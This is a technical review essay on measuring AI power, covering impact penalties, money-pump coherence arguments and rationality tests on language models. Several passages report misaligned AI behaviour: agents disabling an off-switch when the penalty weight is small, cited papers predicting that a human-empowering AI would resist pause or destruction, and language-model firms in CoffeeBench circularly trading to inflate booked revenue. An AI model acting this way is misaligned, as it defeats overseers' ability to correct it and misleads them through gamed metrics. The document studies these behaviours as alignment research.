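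| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Learns by trial and error, compares one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Penalizes losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
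| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agents failed differently because they used different baselines for comparison. The agent that compared with the starting state stopped the pallet, because a moving pallet changes what the agent can achieve. The agent that compared with a world in which it had never acted saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world.

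The trial-and-error agent failed Correction because its penalty for disabling the switch was too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for each step that the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting for one step gives 249, because attainable utility counts the best the agent could do for the auxiliary goal afterward, and it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of roughly 250. The planning agents avoid this by comparing "disable, then wait" with "wait, then keep waiting".

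Five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number, so they took this as evidence that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. One limit of the method is that an agent with λ above 1 never went to the goal. Reaching it ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the adjusted reward is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

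Only Correction comes close to testing whether an agent resists control, and that level has about 19 states.

### SafeLife

The 2020 experiments used much larger environments. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. The agent earns reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the reward, but the side-effect score measures how much they differ at the end from how they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

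Random rewards for individual states would be impractical to learn from in a game with billions of them, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to predict its attainable utility for this reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty in place. They compared this agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

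| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. Agents trained with a cruder penalty on any change from the initial state caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks, but they earned less reward, and in the third task they usually earned nothing. The researchers tuned their settings on the easy task and tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would behave in new levels.

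In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals reduced side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight worked worse than one. Turner and his coauthors suspected that destroying patterns lowers optimal value for most reward functions, so almost any single one is enough to detect the damage, but this doesn't explain why adding more makes the results worse. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner wrote that he knew of no theory that explained the SafeLife results. In a note added in 2021, he predicted problems when an agent's effects are far away, since a change on the other side of the world may not affect the agent's own auxiliary values.

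Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), fairly describes the behavior in both sets of environments as conservative and option-preserving. But this behavior does not show that the penalty prevents an agent from seeking power, because an agent can leave every green cell alone in a game with nothing worth seizing.

### Penalizing gains toward the agent's own goal

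An agent that gains power usually does so to serve its own goal, and its ability to achieve that goal could in principle rise while its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals barely moves. In a later review of the 2018 post, TurnTrout asks what would happen if an agent maximized a utility function while penalizing itself for becoming more able to maximize that same function. The auxiliary goal is then the agent's own goal, and its attainable utility stands in for power. Turner's reason for wanting this was his conjecture that catastrophes come from agents seeking power. In his *Reframing Impact* posts of 2020, the penalty took this form:

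$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\mid a\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\mid\varnothing\right],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the gain in attainable utility compared with waiting, with losses counted as 0. It leaves out the current step's reward, so the agent can collect reward without penalty as long as it doesn't improve its position. The denominator is what the agent would give up by waiting for one step. If waiting is optimal, the denominator is 0 and the agent waits.

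Suppose the agent is in room A, with γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for being in room B. Crossing puts it in a state worth 10, and staying leaves it in a state worth 9, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so the penalty for crossing is 1.11λ, or λ/γ. If the reward depends only on the present state, every optimal action that beats waiting gets this same penalty, whether it is a short walk or a coup, because the numerator and denominator grow in proportion.

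Turner chose this scaling so that the penalty would not fade as an agent became more powerful. It does that, but it also makes the penalty a poor measure of how much power the agent has gained. Critics argued that such an agent would probably either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ, and the calculation above partly supports this. In Turner's test on the Correction level, the agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. He later said he sympathized with the view that the variant isn't quite right.

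Attainable utility for the agent's own goal can also move in the opposite direction from POWER. When an agent that wants to be in the dead end goes there from the junction, its attainable utility rises from 9 to 10, while its POWER, under independent uniform rewards, falls from 0.74 to 0.50. Under a penalty on gains, this move would count as an increase in power, even though it leaves the agent with no choices.

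### Later work

The most direct extension of the original penalty is by Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent can't see the true state, so its penalty compares what it believes before and after acting:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\left[u^{(i)}(S)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\left[u^{(i)}(S)\right]\right|$$

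Here b and b′ are the agent's beliefs about the state before and after the action, and the u's are k auxiliary functions. The penalty ranks fourth among five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and above doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, with large enough gaps between the weights, every optimal policy waits for human approval and leaves the switch working. The penalty accounts for only part of that result, since the agent has separate objectives for deference and for the switch. In this one-round form, the penalty compares how good the states themselves are rather than the best the agent could do from them. It measures a change in ability only if the designers include an auxiliary function that tracks an ability, as Nayebi does with a function that equals 1 when the off-switch works.

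Research on language-model agents has mostly assessed particular actions rather than an agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), evaluations of these agents have mainly studied harmful and irreversible actions, for example by having the agents use simulated tools. Other systems block risky tool calls while the agent is running.

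Several papers object to the choice of whose attainable utility is measured. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Because the penalty tracks one agent's abilities, it can fail to count ability that passes to another system. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that an agent should consider how its actions affect what other agents can achieve, which can steer it away from side effects that harm them.

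*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further by having an AI system try to increase human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes the same approach and defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. Both papers predict that such a system would protect its own existence, because people can do more with its help. The 2025 paper adds that the system might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, but only when refusing increased total human power by its own measure.

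## Resource holdings in non-exploitability arguments

Suppose a customer will pay $1 to upgrade a pepperoni pizza to mushroom, $1 to upgrade mushroom to anchovy, and $1 to upgrade anchovy to pepperoni. After three trades the customer has the original pizza and $3 less. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses this example to show why arguments about coherence depend on a resource such as money. If the swaps were free, the customer might simply like variety. The lost $3 is evidence of a mistake, provided the customer would rather have kept it. Wentworth concludes that the customer either has no utility function over toppings or does not always prefer more money given the same topping. The customer could still be maximizing a utility function over something else, such as the history of upgrades.

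Money can play the same part for someone who doesn't care about it at all. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he could have saved 29 more lives with the same money. To leave no improvement of this kind available, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, for instance by taking every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejecting every option that costs more. (This is only approximate when the options are large. With $4 million left, Robert can't buy an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he may have to settle for one that saves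 8 lives for $4 million.)

### What counts as a resource

According to Wentworth, money meets two conditions in these examples. More of it is better, all else equal, and amounts of it add up. Restaurant vouchers that nobody can combine would fail the second condition.

Goods other than money can meet both conditions. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with.

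Whether more is better depends on the agent. *CoffeeBench* (2026) is a simulated coffee market in which language models run the firms. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran two roasting firms that both had a revenue target, they sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. This happened in every run. The coffee and the bills canceled out, but each firm booked $30,000 of revenue. An observer who counted coffee or cash would see a pointless circle, though by the measure the firms were trying to increase, both had gained. (Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same target, turned the trade down.)

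### When nobody can pump the agent

The reasoning about pizza extends to any finite set of goods. Let w(x, y) be the most that an agent would pay to swap x for y. If w(x, y) is −2, the agent makes the swap only if it receives at least $2. Assume that every swap has a price, and that payments don't affect the agent's preferences over the goods, so it would pay as much for mushrooms after losing $100 as before. The second assumption is strong, because someone might sensibly buy a painting for $1,000 when rich and sell it for $500 when poor.

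A cycle is a series of swaps that ends with the good it started from. If the payments around some cycle add up to more than 0, a trader can lead the agent around it and keep the money, which is why philosophers call such a cycle a money pump. No cycle has a positive total exactly when there is a list of values u, one number for each good, such that

$$w(x,y)\le u(y)-u(x)\quad\text{for all goods }x\text{ and }y$$

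In other words, the agent never pays more for a swap than the swap is worth according to u.

Such a list rules out pumps. When we sum the inequality around any cycle, each good's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand side is therefore 0, so the agent's total payment is at most 0.

For the converse, suppose no cycle has a positive total. Pick any good as the start, and let u(y) be the largest total that the agent would pay along any path of swaps from the start to y. There is a largest total because a path that visits the same good twice contains a cycle, and cutting out the cycle never lowers the total. Only paths without repeats matter, and there are finitely many of those. Now take the best path to x and add a swap from x to y. The result is a path to y with a total of u(x) + w(x, y), and u(y) is at least as large as the total of any path to y. So

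$$u(y)\ge u(x)+w(x,y)$$

which is the required inequality, rearranged. For the customer who loses $3, the construction fails because another trip around the cycle always gives a larger total.

A customer with the following prices is safe:

| Swap | Most the customer pays | Least the customer accepts to swap back |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni to mushroom | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Mushroom to anchovy | $1.00 | $1.50 |
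| Pepperoni to anchovy | $2.00 | $2.50 |

If the paths start from pepperoni, the values are 0 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for anchovy. If they start from anchovy, the values are −2.5 for pepperoni, −1.5 for mushroom and 0 for anchovy. Anchovy is worth $1 more than mushroom in the first list and $1.50 more in the second. Both lists fit every price in the table.

Economists use the same mathematics to design auctions. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) credits Rochet (1987) with adapting a proof from Rockafellar's textbook on convex analysis to show that suitable payments exist exactly when a cycle condition of this kind holds. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) gives a version with the signs reversed, in which no cycle may have a negative total and the construction uses shortest paths instead of largest totals.

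### From avoiding losses to maximizing

An agent that maximized u plus its money would pay up to u(y) − u(x) to swap x for y, and would accept the same amount to swap back. A much weaker condition is enough to protect an agent from money pumps. The customer in the table pays at most $1 to get mushroom instead of pepperoni and wants $1.50 to swap back, so a trader who made both swaps would lose 50 cents. The customer's behavior therefore only narrows the extra value of mushroom to between $1 and $1.50. The values are exact only if the prices around every cycle add up to 0, so that all paths between two goods have the same total.

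Robert's choices can also fit more than one price for a life. If he takes every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000. Offering him an option at $550,000 would narrow the range. But the pizza customer would refuse to trade at $1.25 in either direction, so more offers wouldn't identify a single price.

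Such refusals can waste money even though nobody can use the customer as a money pump. Suppose the customer has one pepperoni pizza and one mushroom pizza, and values each separately. A waiter offers to change the pepperoni to mushroom for $1.10, and another diner offers a pepperoni pizza and $1.40 for the mushroom one. The customer refuses both offers. Accepting them would have left the customer with one pizza of each kind and 30 cents more. No single value explains both refusals, because the first implies that mushroom is worth at most $1.10 more than pepperoni and the second implies at least $1.40 more. Yudkowsky's test of whether Robert could have done better by moving the same money around would detect this waste.

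### Incomplete preferences

A gap like this can also occur without prices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred. Continuity requires that a high enough chance of the best outcome makes up for a small risk of the worst.

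Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. De Finetti's theorem about betting does, but it constrains only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Deriving the axioms from the avoidance of losses therefore requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg. He calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, as between two pots of ten dollars, where an extra dollar would decide the choice. An agent with this gap could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar.

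Its preferences don't require it to make these swaps, though. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would therefore keep the album. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it can foresee both the trades on offer and its own later choices, this rule protects it from every money pump for completeness without making it act against any preference. The rule requires the agent to remember past offers. The pizza customer doesn't need such a rule, because the customer always keeps the current option when neither is clearly better.

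Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He accepts that an agent with foresight can avoid the standard pump for circular preferences, but he constructs other pumps that work on such agents, and he argues that avoiding a pump by sticking to a plan has its own problems. His claims are about what rationality requires. Thornley asks what capable AI systems will do, and a system could follow a rule that Gustafsson considers irrational.

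Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behavior, but he objects to the argument for continuity. An agent violates continuity if it will never risk a terrible outcome for the sake of a better one, however small the risk. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance. That may be unwise, but the penny buys a lower risk, so the agent has not suffered a sure loss. Even a complete answer to Thornley would therefore not establish expected utility maximization, because the argument for continuity would still fail.

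*Why Not Subagents?* replies to Thornley by looking at missed gains instead of losses. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza, and either can veto a change. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David have no preference between anchovy and either mushroom or pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree in advance to accept both trades, the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David. When the two offers aren't equally likely, they can randomize whether to veto some trades, so that they get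 anchovy as often as before but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The post argues that any system with this pattern of preferences has an incentive to complete them in a similar way.

The post lists several weak points in the argument. The friends think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A pizza's value may change over time, depending on what the friends could still exchange it for, and they may disagree about which offers are likely. Critics add that making contracts takes resources, and that private information can prevent even rational traders from reaching deals that would benefit them both.

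A more basic objection is that an agent able to compare whole plans would already accept both trades in the example, without first completing its preferences, because making both trades is better by John's values and by David's. For those two offers, it would behave as if anchovy ranked between mushroom and pepperoni, but it might behave differently with other offers. Planning ahead can therefore push an agent toward more complete behavior, but the agent can avoid losses without its behavior becoming fully complete.

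### Money as a unit of value

In the result about cycles, u is measured in units of the resource. If the customer quotes prices in cents instead of dollars, every value becomes 100 times larger, but the customer's choices don't change. Yudkowsky observes that the unit could be anything the agent values, such as ten seconds of watching a cat chase a laser pointer.

The amount of money the agent has does not appear in the result. Since payments don't affect what the agent would pay, customers with $5 and $5 million can have identical prices and values. If both go around the cycle once and lose $3, they have made the same mistake, though the first has lost most of her money and the second hardly any.

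Using an agent's stock of money to measure its power therefore requires a separate claim about what money can be converted into. Whether agents that avoid exploitation would accumulate money is another question.

### Finding resources without assuming agents

These examples take it as given that money is a resource. Wentworth asks how a program could find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, without assuming that the world contains agents. He calls this the measuring stick problem. A solution would also help identify agents, since one could find the resources first and then look for systems that don't waste them.

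The difficulty is that resources are usually defined in terms of agents. Money is a resource because people accept it, and "more is better" means better for someone. Readers of Wentworth's proposal suggested defining resources as structures that turn small actions into large, distant effects, as a dollar can turn a few taps on a screen into a delivery from across the world. But a weapon in an enemy's hands makes an agent worse off, so the definition has to specify resources under the agent's control, which makes it depend on an agent again. Another reader asked about a person who understands the world extremely well but owns nothing and knows nobody. She will soon turn her understanding into money and allies, but it is unclear whether the understanding itself counts as a resource.

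By 2024, Wentworth was using an approach that doesn't involve resources. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers a deterministic Markov decision process that runs for a fixed number of steps, where only the final state has value. If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal. The theorem describes the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case.

The proof works backward from the final states. An earlier state's value is the highest final value that the agent can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to an available next state with the highest value. Suppose that, at the same time step, the policy goes from one state to x when it could have gone to y, and from another state to y when it could have gone to x. If the policy is optimal, x and y must have the same value, and so must the final states it reaches from them. If such equalities link all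 the final states, directly or through a chain, all of them must be equally good. Otherwise, the equalities divide the final states into groups. The policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so one can rank the groups and use each group's rank as its value.

For example, if every state is one step away from every other, an agent that always stays where it is can be optimal only if all states are equally good. In the four-state environment, a policy that always makes the same choice at the junction can be optimal even if some states are better than others. One that goes right, for instance, is optimal when the two rooms have a value of 1 and the dead end has a value of 0. The theorem does not exclude any of these policies, because only the junction offers a choice between the dead end and the rooms.

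The agent that never moves also shows how this theorem differs from the result about payments. A pizza customer who demands $1 for any swap also refuses to move for free, but nobody can money-pump that customer, and many lists of values are consistent with those prices. In the toy theorem, moves are free, so an optimal agent that refuses all of them must have nothing to gain from any.

The theorem must restrict rewards to final states, because if earlier states could carry rewards, any policy could be made optimal by rewarding whatever it does. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, and Wentworth says that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about this. In the comments, he stresses that the theorem needs a notion of space and time but no notion of resources. A commenter objected that assuming values over final states takes for granted most of what coherence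 theorems are meant to establish, and that there is a large step from having preferences about a resource to relentlessly maximizing it. This objection does seem to limit what the theorem can support. Dropping the resource also makes power harder to measure, because the values are now just ranks and there is no stock to count.

### Tests on language models

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing AI systems with theorems of the same form as the result about cycles. A set of answers passes exactly when some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both could explain it. Such tests don't require known correct answers. Andrews also reviews earlier studies, including one in which Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps and Dutch books against language models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

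Models do best at dividing a budget between goods. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example of contradictory choices in this task. A shopper buys one basket for $11 when a second basket would have cost $8. Later, at different prices, she buys the second basket for $9 when the first would have cost $7. Someone who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to her at the higher one would make $5.

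The usual consistency score is the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before such contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, a much older model, though their tests used only two goods and few budgets. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT and DeepSeek models averaged 1.000 on choices involving risk, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953. People in comparable experiments average between 0.881 and 0.980.

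Results are worse when the options are statements instead of quantities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this claim by writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and comparing every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any less attractive one.

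| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. But preferential gaps don't explain the failures. An extra dollar may leave someone with such a gap undecided between the egg and the album, and a model that likewise ignored every improvement would pass. A model fails only if it chooses an option less often after that option improves.

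Reasoning helped all three models, but larger size did not consistently help. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models complied better with the four axioms when they reasoned before answering. On moral choices, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that a single ranking of principles could explain 36 of 60 sets of answers from five models. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets explained this way.

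The most direct measurements of exploitability concern probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40% to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 78.33%. If bets paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, a trader who bought the first two and sold the third would make about 3.3 cents whatever the stock did.

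Doubling every bet doubles such a profit, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats exploitability as a yes-or-no matter. Andrews and Sarkar instead divide the guaranteed profit by the total amount staked, which gives 1.1 cents per dollar in the example. On average, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B would lose about 0.2 cents per dollar and Mistral Small 3.2 about 20 cents. The other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. The models' accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

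Andrews and Sarkar then found that GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed loss increased when questions linked two stocks or several days. Many irrelevant remarks from the user, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning, also increased it, the worst by about tenfold. Normally each question went to a separate session, so the model could not compare its answers. When the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities at once, the loss fell almost to zero. Much of this model's exploitability therefore comes from answering related questions separately, and a trader could profit from it only if someone had agreed to honor all of those answers as bets.

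## When the three measures agree and when they conflict

An agent that avoids exploitation doesn't trade its money away for nothing, but how much power the money gives it depends on what it can do with it. In the simplest case, more money only adds to the agent's options. Whatever it could do with four dollars it can still do with five, if necessary by leaving the fifth in a drawer. The three measures then agree, and the proof takes two lines. Let O be the agent's option set when it has less of a resource and O⁺ its option set when it has more, so that O⁺ contains everything in O. Let R(x) be the value of option x for a goal R. Then

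$$\max_{x\in O^+}R(x)\ \ge\ \max_{x\in O}R(x)\quad\text{for every goal }R$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{x\in O^+}R(x)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{x\in O}R(x)\Big]\quad\text{for every distribution }\mathcal D$$

If extra money adds options without removing any, and leaves the reward for the present state unchanged, the best option for each goal is at least as good as before. The money therefore can't lower the attainable utility of any goal. It can't lower POWER either. There the options are discounted visit counts from the next step onward, and the inequality still holds after averaging over goals and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ.

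A converse also holds if the agent can randomize between its options. If the richer position lacks even one option that the poorer position has, the richer position is worse for some goal. This follows from the hyperplane separation theorem, a result in geometry that Tarsney uses in his proofs. Having more of a resource is therefore harmless for every goal exactly when it removes no options.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, build this into a model of an agent that acts in several regions of a universe. At each step, the agent assigns resources to the regions, and its available actions in each region depend on the resources assigned there. It can leave resources unassigned, so having more never removes an action. They conclude that resources are never detrimental and have positive value when the best strategy the agent could hope for includes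 an action that requires them.

### What each coin adds

Suppose a row of end states has entry fees. The nearest is free, the next costs one coin, the one after that costs two, and so on, so an agent with w coins can choose among w + 1 end states. The agent is perfectly patient and doesn't care about leftover coins. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is (w + 1)/(w + 2). The last column gives the attainable utility, per step, of being in the end state that costs two coins.

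| Coins | End states open | POWER | Attainable utility of the two-coin end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/5 | 1 |

As before, each extra end state adds less to POWER than the last. For the agent that wants the two-coin end state, only the second coin makes a difference.

Returns can also diminish when rewards aren't uniform. A new end state helps only by the amount its reward exceeds the best reward already available, and this amount can't grow as more states open. So if the distribution treats all end states alike, each coin adds at most as much POWER as the one before it. If one of a hundred end states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, every coin adds 1/100 until all the states are open. If instead one has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, the first coin raises POWER from 0.99 to 1 and the rest add nothing.

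The pattern fails when options come in bundles. If the only thing for sale is a three-coin passport that makes ten more end states reachable, POWER stays at 1/2 for the first two coins and jumps to 11/12 with the third.

### Indirect utility

Economists have a standard name for the best that a budget can buy. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, define a consumer's indirect utility as

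$$v(p,w)=\max_{x}\ u(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot x\le w$$

Here x is a bundle of goods, p is the list of prices, w is the consumer's wealth and u is her utility function. Wealth w corresponds to resource holdings, v corresponds to attainable utility for the goal u, and the average of v over many possible u corresponds to average optimal value.

Extra wealth makes more bundles affordable, so v can't fall, by the same argument as before. Wolitzky's *Lectures 3—4* distinguishes this from the stronger result that v always rises, which requires positive prices and "local non-satiation". Local non-satiation means that, from any bundle, some arbitrarily small change would make the consumer better off, so spare money can always buy a slight improvement. An agent that wants only the two-coin end state does not meet this condition, so its first and third coins are worthless to it.

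The size of the increase depends partly on how one writes the utility function. Levin and Milgrom show this by replacing u with (u − c)³, where c is the utility the consumer can reach at her present wealth. The new function ranks every bundle as the old one did, so the consumer buys the same things, but the marginal value of wealth at her present wealth becomes zero. This doesn't matter when one studies a single consumer's choices, but POWER averages values across goals, so whoever computes it has to choose a scale for each goal. Rescaling the goals can change how much POWER a dollar adds, but it can't make the dollar reduce POWER, because the dollar doesn't hurt any goal in the average.

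### Four ways to order option sets

An agent usually has to give up some options to get others, and Tarsney asks which comparisons of option sets still predict what it will choose. In his framework, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Its option set consists of all the lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to valuing every outcome equally.

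An ordering of positions is *weakly* convergent if such an agent, offered two positions, is at least as likely to choose the higher one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every permitted distribution. Tarsney proves the following:

| Ordering | A position ranks higher if its option set contains | Strongest convergence |
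|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | the other option set, and more | strict |
| Interiority | the other option set, with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabeled copy of the other option set, and more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabeled copy, with room to spare in every direction | strict |

A free coin is an example of inclusion. If rewards are independent and continuous, an agent with no coins has an even chance of preferring the end state that the coin opens. Otherwise the coin makes no difference and the agent picks at random. Overall, it takes the coin with probability 3/4. An agent that already has 98 coins takes another with probability 0.505. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they depend on the distribution.

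Interiority is a stronger relation. Suppose three parties are equally likely to win an election. A small budget lets a donor raise any one party's chance to 40%, leaving the others with 30% each. A large budget lets a donor raise it to 60%, leaving 20% each. A donor who values the three results at 1, 0 and 0 expects 0.4 with the small budget and 0.6 with the large one. A donor who values them at 1, 1 and 0 expects 0.7 and 0.8. Every donor who cares who wins does better with the large budget and would take some risk to get it. If failing to get it means a result worth 0, the donor who likes only one party would accept a risk of up to 1 in 3, and the donor who likes two would accept up to 1 in 8.

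Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may increase an agent's power in this way, though he admits this involves a good deal of idealization. The coins in the row of end states don't increase the agent's power in this way, because an agent that can already reach an end state with certainty cannot improve its chance of getting there.

Permuted inclusion compares only the pattern of outcomes an agent can bring about, not which outcomes they are. Suppose the agent can't throw coins away and might care about having some left over. With no coins, it can only reach the free end state with no coins left. With one coin, it can reach the free end state with the coin left, or the next state with no coins left. An agent that wants to reach the free end state with no coins left is therefore worse off with the coin. But the two outcomes available with the coin include a relabeled copy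 of the one available without it, so a random agent is at least as likely to take the coin as to refuse it. If all these combinations have independent uniform rewards, POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as before, even though the attainable utility of that goal has fallen to zero.

Tarsney also shows why permuted inclusion can't guarantee more than this. In his example, going up leads to three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down ranks higher under permuted inclusion. Yet an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, and these preferences are equally likely. With independent uniform utilities,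 the average optimal value is 0.50 for going up and about 0.53 for going down, so a position can have a higher average optimal value without attracting more agents.

### The vault and the market

Suppose an agent has to choose between two places and cannot reverse its choice. A vault contains five coins and leads to one end state. A market contains one coin and leads to three other end states. Neither place has anything for sale.

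The vault is better on resource holdings, with five coins to the market's one. The market is better on POWER, with 3/4 to the vault's 1/2, again assuming perfect patience and independent uniform rewards. Attainable utility depends on the goal. If the agent wants to be in the vault's end state, the vault is worth 1 per step and the market 0, and the reverse is true if it wants one of the market's end states. Inclusion does not rank the two places, since each has options that the other lacks. Permuted inclusion ranks the market higher, because swapping the vault's end state with one in the market turns the vault's only option into one of the market's three. If the rewards are continuous as well as independent, three in four random agents choose the market.

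The coin count matches the preferences of a miser who wants coins for their own sake and has no way to earn more. For anyone else, the coins matter only if someone will accept them. If a merchant opens a hatch in the vault and sells access to one more end state for each coin, the five coins raise the vault's total to six end states. Its POWER rises to 6/7, which puts it above the market even though the number of coins in the vault hasn't changed.

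The merchant changed what writers on welfare call a "conversion factor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, whether people can turn resources into something they are able to do or be depends on these factors, which may be personal, sociopolitical or environmental.

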